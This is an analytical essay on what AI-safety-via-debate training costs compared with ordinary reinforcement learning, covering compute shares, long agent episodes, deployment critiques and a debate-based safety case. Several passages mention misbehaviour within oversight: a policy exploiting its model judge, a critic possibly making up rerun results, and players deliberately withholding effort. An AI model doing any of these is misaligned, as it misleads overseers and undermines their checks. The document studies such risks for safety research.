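DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts this at 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. If debate took four times as much compute, it would have needed another 300,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $600,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3.

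Published figures for closed models show how fast reinforcement learning compute has grown, but not its share of total training compute. Khatri and colleagues report that it grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. If o1's share was 1% and the rest of the compute stayed the same, a tenfold increase would raise the share to 9%. A starting share of 5% would rise to 34%.

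The only claim that reinforcement learning took a share above 50% is secondhand. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that the coding company Cursor spent more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than was spent on pretraining the base model. The post extends the claim to frontier laboratories and cites DeepSeek-R1 as one sign of the shift, but the published share for R1-Zero was under 4%.

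Two studies of how best to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning reach different conclusions about whether reinforcement learning's share should keep growing with the total budget. Shen and colleagues trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. At small budgets, a weak pretrained model limited what reinforcement learning could achieve, while at larger budgets, further pretraining brought diminishing returns. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) analyses a much simplified mathematical model of training. In that model, the best share for reinforcement learning rises at first and then falls, and pretraining always gets the most compute. Neither result comes from a large language model, so a 50%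 share is only an assumption, though a plausible one for some current models.

### Compute, money and research

Reinforcement learning can take a much larger share of a model's cost than of its arithmetic, because it spends a lot of time generating text, which uses processors inefficiently. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, assume that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of a processor's peak speed. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, if reinforcement learning made up 10% of a model's arithmetic, it would make up about 20% of the cost using the main text's range and 45% using the appendix's.

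A team that starts from someone else's model doesn't pay for pretraining. *Glasseek* (2026) describes a search agent built on the released model Qwen3.5-9B. Fine-tuning took about 240 GPU-hours and reinforcement learning about 1,536, so reinforcement learning was 86% of the team's training compute. In *KPHarness* (2026), which trains an agent to play long games, reinforcement learning took at least 12,155 of about 14,800 recorded GPU-hours, or 82%. Replacing that reinforcement learning with debate that uses four times as much compute would add around 250% to either project's total.

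Large developers can be in a similar position when they reuse a base model. The research firm SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base, GPT-4o. If the claim is right, OpenAI had already done the pretraining when it began each new model, and nearly all of the new training compute went into post-training. OpenAI has not published the compute figures needed to calculate each stage's share.

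Debate's overhead is a smaller share of the total cost when research is counted. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models made up only 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The figures were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. If debate added 150% to the cost of OpenAI's final runs and nothing to its experiments, its total spending on research and development compute would rise by 14%. The increase would probably be larger, because a developer would have to test its debate rules in smaller runs first, and debate would make those runs more expensive too.

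A single total also doesn't show how the compute was used. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides reinforcement learning compute into generating attempts, updating the policy and evaluating rewards, and asks researchers to publish this split with the total. For debate, they would also need to list the compute used to generate the critic's text separately. Readers could then tell whether a high value of k came from the critic, the judge or extra training steps.

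### When one episode takes hours

A critique, including its private reasoning, can be half as long as the answer to a maths problem, but it may be a tiny fraction of the episode when an agent works for hours. The critic still has to read the record of what the agent did, and it may have to repeat some of the work to find a mistake.

In *RECLAIM* (2026), agents tried to reproduce the claims of machine learning papers. Over 396 runs, they read 3.6 billion tokens and wrote 57.5 million. The tokens cost $1,059, and the processors that ran the experiments cost $3,776.

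One of the agents, Qwen3.6-27B, cost an average of $10.45 per run. Suppose a proposer does a research task at that price, and a critic reads a 200,000-token record of it and writes 5,000 tokens. At the same token prices, the critic adds about $0.10, or 1% of the proposer's cost. If the critic also reruns a quarter of the work, it adds 26%, and if it reruns everything, it adds 101%.

The training method of Kenton and colleagues, which compares alternatives for one turn at a time, makes long episodes relatively cheap to debate. With four alternatives per turn, it takes five answers and eight critiques to get four answers that the policy learns from, while one-player training needs only the four answers. If w is the cost of a critique as a fraction of the cost of an answer, then, leaving out judging and weight updates:

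**k = (5 + 8w) ÷ 4**

| What the critic does | w | k | Added to total cost if s = 50% and f = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the record | 0.01 | 1.27 | 14% |
| Also reruns a quarter of the work | 0.26 | 1.77 | 39% |
| Also reruns all of the work | 1.01 | 3.27 | 114% |

These ratios apply only if debate needs no more updates than RLHF to improve a model's answers by the same amount. If debate learns as slowly as it did in the Gemini runs, the ratios would be higher.

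A critic that only reads the record can catch a step that contradicts it, but may miss an experiment that the agent ran incorrectly or a result that would not replicate. Theory gives little reason to expect that a critic can generally avoid repeating the agent's work. In the doubly-efficient protocol, the critic carries out the whole procedure itself. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) allows the critic in prover-estimator debate a polynomial factor more compute than the proposer. If that factor grew with the square of the task's length, doubling the length would quadruple the factor.

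However, a critic could save work when the judge would otherwise do careful checks itself. If a judge without a critic reruns a quarter of the task for each of its eight votes, judging costs about $21, twice as much as the episode. A critic could rerun that quarter once for $2.60 and show the judge the result. The judge would have to see the actual output of the rerun, because rewarding the critic for winning could train it to make up results.

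Waiting time also depends on whether the critic only reads the episode or has to repeat it. If an episode takes 12 hours, reading it adds minutes, while repeating it all adds another 12 hours unless the critic can run parts of the work in parallel.

### Costs after deployment

The Qwen researchers expect a deployed model to answer without debate. If it does, a developer can spread the training overhead over every answer the model gives.

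In their 2023 protocol, Brown-Cohen and colleagues planned to keep the debate running after training. When a user asks a question, the critic still examines the proposer's answer, and the user can trust the answer if the critic points out no flaw. Human labour is needed only during training. But this rule works only if the critic finds no fault with good answers. The Qwen project's critic condemned right and wrong answers alike, so it would have been useless as a filter.

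Checking answers this way could easily cost more than debate training. Suppose that a developer spends $100 million on training and $200 million on answering users, and that a critique adds 50% to the cost of an answer. Using debate for a tenth of the reinforcement learning adds $15 million if s is 50% and k is 4, while critiquing every deployed answer adds $100 million. Epoch AI points out that although developers pay for inference with every use, the price of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly. Critiques would therefore get cheaper over time, but so would the answers.

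Buhl and colleagues go further and assume that training itself continues. Their paper sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for an agent that does AI research inside an AI company. The agent works in an isolated data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The developer holds a debate on every action the agent takes and retrains the agent at regular intervals.

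This continued training is part of the safety argument because a model that was honest in training might behave differently on new tasks, and the debates are meant to detect and correct the change. Retraining less often would save compute, but the bound on the total harm from bad decisions grows in proportion to the interval between retraining runs.

A critique and one verdict cost $0.13 for the Gemini pair, so debating 1,000 actions at that rate would cost $130. That would be a large overhead on a $10 research task, but a small one on the kind of run Buhl and colleagues imagine, which replaces one to two weeks of human labour.

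The finished paper needs a more extensive check. The developer trains a version of the model to convergence to assess the paper, then holds several debates and uses the paper only if it passes all of them. If a sound paper has an independent 95% chance of passing each debate, it passes ten in a row 60% of the time, so the developer would need an average of 1.7 runs for each sound paper it accepts. A flawed paper with a 30% chance of passing each debate would almost never pass all ten, though a judge that consistently misses the flaw could pass it every time.

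During training, developers would also have to show that neither player was deliberately avoiding strategies that would earn more reward. One test Buhl and colleagues suggest is to train the critic further against a fixed proposer and see whether the proposer's reward falls. They consider making such a test reliable an open problem, so nobody can yet estimate its cost.

### Can a developer afford it?

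In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) called a training method "training competitive" if a team with a reasonable lead could use it "without completely throwing away that lead". He thought debate might do fairly well by this standard because self-play had already worked for Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft. His main concern was that relying on a human judge would limit the training data, so the players would have to learn from fewer games.

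Hubinger suggested training a model to predict the human verdicts, but warned that this could create new safety problems. The Gemini runs support both points, since using a model as the judge removed the human bottleneck, but the one-player policy learned to exploit that judge.

How quickly the players learn determines whether a developer that uses debate keeps its lead. Suppose training takes 60 days, 30 of them for reinforcement learning, and the developer uses debate for all 30. If each step takes 1.5 times as long, debate adds 15 days. If debate also needs three times as many steps, it adds 105 days in total. A team with a two-month lead would still be ahead after the first delay but not after the second.

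Julian Michael, who worked on several of the debate experiments with people and language models, expected the cost to be higher. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, he argued that models weren't very good at judging or debating, so debate would probably need a lot of human feedback. He thought a competitive result would take the kind of investment that RLHF pipelines receive, which would favour organisations with plenty of people and compute.

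The 2026 experiments only partly support this. Google DeepMind used no human judges in its training loop, and the Qwen project estimated the cost of a run at $250. But both worked on mathematics, where the researchers could tell whether their debate rules were working by checking the final answers. Michael's estimate may still be right for research reports or policy advice, where developing a good judge would take much more human work.

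These judgements concern what debate costs, but a cheaper method may also stop improving sooner. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods look better with a small budget and worse with a large one. They describe the benefit of reinforcement learning with an S-shaped curve:

**gain = (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)**

R₀ is the starting performance, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Overhead raises C_mid, and a more reliable reward might raise A.

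Suppose that accuracy starts at 66%, as in the Gemini runs, and that the peaks in those runs are the ceilings, 72.6% for one-player training and 74.7% for debate. Suppose also that debate needs four times as much compute to get halfway to its ceiling and that B is 1 for both methods. One-player training is then ahead until compute reaches about 8.4 times its C_mid, when debate overtakes it. This comparison favours one-player training because the curve assumes that accuracy levels off at the ceiling, whereas in the actual runs it fell after the peak.

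A cheaper training run can cost more overall if the developer can't tell when it has started to damage the model. In the earlier example, debate adds $15 million to the cost of a $100 million model. If the developer notices the damage and only has to repeat a tenth of the reinforcement learning, the loss is about $5 million, so paying $15 million for debate to avoid it makes no sense. If the damage makes the whole model unusable, debate is worth the money when it lowers the risk of that by more than 15 percentage points.
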